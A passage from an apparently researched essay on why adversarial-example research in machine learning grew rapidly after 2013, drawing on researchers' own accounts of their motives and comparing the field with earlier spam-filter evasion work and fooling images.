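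Carlini broke many of the defences himself. In *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024), he says he has co-authored more attacks on adversarial example defences than everyone else combined. When the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution asked him in the episode *The Adversarial Mind* whether this was literally true, he said it probably was, if one counts the defences broken and considers only image classifiers. He thought this was mainly because he enjoys the work and gets to it before others do.

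If the contest attracted thousands of people, nearly all of them joined as defenders, and most of their defences never faced an outside attacker. A weaker version of this explanation is more plausible. Goodfellow said in his 2018 lecture that the small-perturbation game had gained a lot of attention because it is simple and yet has been extremely difficult for a defender to win. A newcomer could understand the rules in an afternoon, run a published attack, and claim a better score, which is attractive even if nobody ever answers the claim.

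A competition and a free software library made the field easier to enter. Google Brain ran the competition at the NIPS conference in 2017, with separate tracks for attacks and defences. Papernot and Goodfellow created the library, CleverHans, which contained standard attacks. Papernot said in an interview for RE•WORK's *Deep Learning Security* that benchmarks such as ImageNet had encouraged healthy competition in computer vision, and that he and Goodfellow wanted to do the same for security. Goodfellow ended his 2018 lecture by inviting people who wanted to work on defences to start with CleverHans.

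USENIX's speaker biography *Nicolas Papernot* calls CleverHans "widely adopted", but it is a promotional source and gives no number of users. Download counts would also combine attackers with defenders, as does the total of roughly 2,000 submissions to the 2018 NeurIPS contest. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Its funding may have kept people in the field or brought in new ones, but it came too late to explain the rise from 2016 to 2018.

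### What early researchers said about their motives

Several people who shaped the field have said what led them to it. Their accounts are more direct evidence of motive than any count, but they come from a few successful researchers, some of whom were looking back years later.

Papernot came from computer security. He joined Patrick McDaniel's laboratory at Penn State in 2014, and a few months later McDaniel suggested that he look for vulnerabilities in machine learning systems. While reading about deep networks, he found a video of a lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, explained how training passes a model's error back through its layers to improve the parameters. Papernot realised that he might use the same technique to find damaging changes to the input. This led to his and McDaniel's first paper on the subject, in the summer of 2015.

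In this account, Papernot started from a habit of security researchers, who look for ways to break a technology that people are beginning to rely on. He chose deep learning because it was popular. He mentioned neither the 2013 discovery nor any defence. He must have learned of the earlier demonstrations before he published, but by his own telling he was already looking for a weakness.

Goodfellow, who helped to write the 2013 paper, has explained why he thought more people should work on adversarial examples. In insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017), an interview by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, he called them the beginning of a new field, machine learning security. Engineers had found it very hard to secure a working system after building it, and he was excited that researchers could anticipate the problems of machine learning early enough to avoid this. His argument depends on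 the failure being real and the technology being young, so it would hold even if no defence had worked yet.

In his 2018 lecture, he also gave reasons unrelated to security. Adversarial training had improved ordinary accuracy in some cases, and a variant of it worked very well with few labelled examples. He thought adversarial examples might also help explain human perception. Many researchers, he said, took inspiration from Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Adversarial examples suggest that networks, too, often get the right answer for the wrong reason, so these researchers saw the failures as clues to how networks work.

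Mądry's reasons were similar. He had made his name in the theory of algorithms and turned to machine learning shortly after he joined MIT in 2015, when the campus was excited about it. According to MIT News' *Doing machine learning the right way*, he wanted to find out whether the excitement was justified, because deep learning seemed to work and nobody could explain why. He called networks' complete vulnerability to adversarial examples "an eye-opening finding", because it showed that models people think of as superhuman had not solved the intended task. In slides from 2018, he described adversarial work as "stress-testing our solutions".

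The success of deep learning and doubts about it therefore drew in the researcher behind adversarial training, the best-known partial defence. He and his colleagues had not yet made adversarial training work, so its success could not have attracted him.

Carlini gives most of the credit to luck. He calls 2016 "exactly the right time" to start, because enough was known about the problem for the papers to make sense, but so little that many easy ideas were left. He says his work was very similar to earlier attacks on support vector machines and decision trees, but seemed exciting because deep learning had just become the hot topic. He had not read that earlier work when he wrote his own paper.

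Carlini says he attacks systems mainly because it's fun, and that a defence is "just a puzzle waiting to be solved". He also thinks people can't fix a system unless they know it is broken. Defences that fail are as useful for his purposes as ones that nearly succeed, and he would have run out of puzzles if people had stopped proposing defences. Such accounts need some caution because memory can be wrong. In 2024 he wrote that he began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, but his most famous paper on the subject came out two years earlier.

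Kolter and Wong came closest to entering the field because other people's defences kept failing. They took those failures as a reason to try a different method. Bosch's profile *Zico Kolter* describes his research as a search for machine-learning systems "that we can truly trust", but that general aim doesn't explain why he chose this problem. Wong gives a more specific reason on a University of Pennsylvania web page about his research. He says that testing defences with attacks leaves blind spots and gives unreliable estimates of robustness, and that he and his colleagues developed provable defences instead.

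None of these people says that adversarial training persuaded them to enter the field, but all of them were working on the problem by 2017. A working defence is most likely to have encouraged those who arrived in 2018 or later, so a survey of researchers whose first paper on the subject appeared between 2018 and 2021 would be a much better test of whether adversarial training drew people in.

### Reasons for entering and reasons for staying

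The researchers' later work is easier to trace. Wong's web page describes certified defences alongside his later work on making adversarial training faster and preventing it from overfitting. He went into certification because he distrusted methods without proofs, but he then spent years on adversarial training, which lacks them, because it worked well enough to be worth improving. After its 2017 defence, Mądry's group studied what robust and ordinary networks learn, and then worked on making models easier for people to interpret. Carlini said in 2025 that he had spent most of the previous year on other problems, including privacy, and had written only two or three papers that broke particular defences. The August 2026 list still includes a paper on evading malware detectors with Papernot as an author.

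Adversarial training mostly gave these researchers further problems to work on after they had entered the field. If the same was true of later entrants, the defence would have led each researcher to write more papers without necessarily attracting more researchers. Paper counts alone cannot show whether it attracted more, because five papers could come from one researcher or from five.

Not everyone thought the additional work was worthwhile. A critic writing on an AI safety forum recalled conferences with whole rooms full of posters on variations of small-perturbation attacks and training. He complained that nearly all of them promised to help with AI safety, alignment, robustness or generalisation, and that nearly all were wrong. If he is right, the papers' stated aims don't reliably explain why people wrote them. Researchers may have been drawn to a well-defined problem with an established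 audience, and used safety to justify working on it. But this is one person's recollection, and people can sincerely believe that a narrow problem will lead to something bigger.

### Spam filters and fooling images

Research on evasion before 2013 had convincing attacks, a few remedies that helped, and real spammers who kept adapting to the filters, but the research community remained small. Even together, these were not enough to attract thousands of researchers.

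The obvious explanation is that deep learning was missing from the earlier work, and Carlini's remark about support vector machines supports this. A similar attack attracted far more attention once the target was a neural network. Biggio and Roli, who worked in both periods, also date the surge of attention to 2014, and they attribute it to people's surprise that such impressive technology failed so easily.

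This comparison has weaknesses, because other differences could have contributed to the later growth. Machine learning was much smaller before 2013, so a small community may have been a similar share of the field. Several of the main experiments also used data that outsiders could not easily get, such as Hotmail messages, whereas anyone could download MNIST. A misspelled word in a spam message is also harder to show to an audience than a panda labelled as a gibbon.

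Zhang gives a more recent example of a new technology attracting researchers' attention. The appearance of OpenAI's GPT models was followed by a surge of papers on membership inference attacks, which are attempts to work out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Researchers had studied these attacks on other models for years. Many of the new papers used weak or flawed tests, so the surge seems to have come more from interest in the models than from any advance in the attacks.

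Fooling images are a better comparison for separating the effect of the demonstration from the effect of what came after it, because they too were a failure of deep networks on pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) generated images that look to people like static or abstract patterns but that a network identifies as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. They also retrained networks to classify such images separately, which helped on ImageNet but not on MNIST. The result was at least as striking as the altered panda and appeared within about a year of it, yet fooling images did not develop into a comparable field with budgets, leaderboards and new defences every year.

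One likely reason is that fooling images are harder to turn into a game. An altered photo of a panda keeps its original label, but a patch of static fits none of the classes, so the best answer is to refuse to label it. Researchers then have to decide how strange an image must be before the network should refuse, and how many unusual but genuine photographs it may reject.

The comparison cannot show that this difference was decisive, because there is no matching count of papers on fooling images, and the topic was fairly well known. In February 2017, the blog post *When DNNs go wrong* noted that Nguyen and colleagues' paper was on a list of the top 100 deep learning papers, and used it to introduce a series of papers on adversarial examples. Some readers who were struck by fooling images probably went on to study small perturbations, the more convenient problem.
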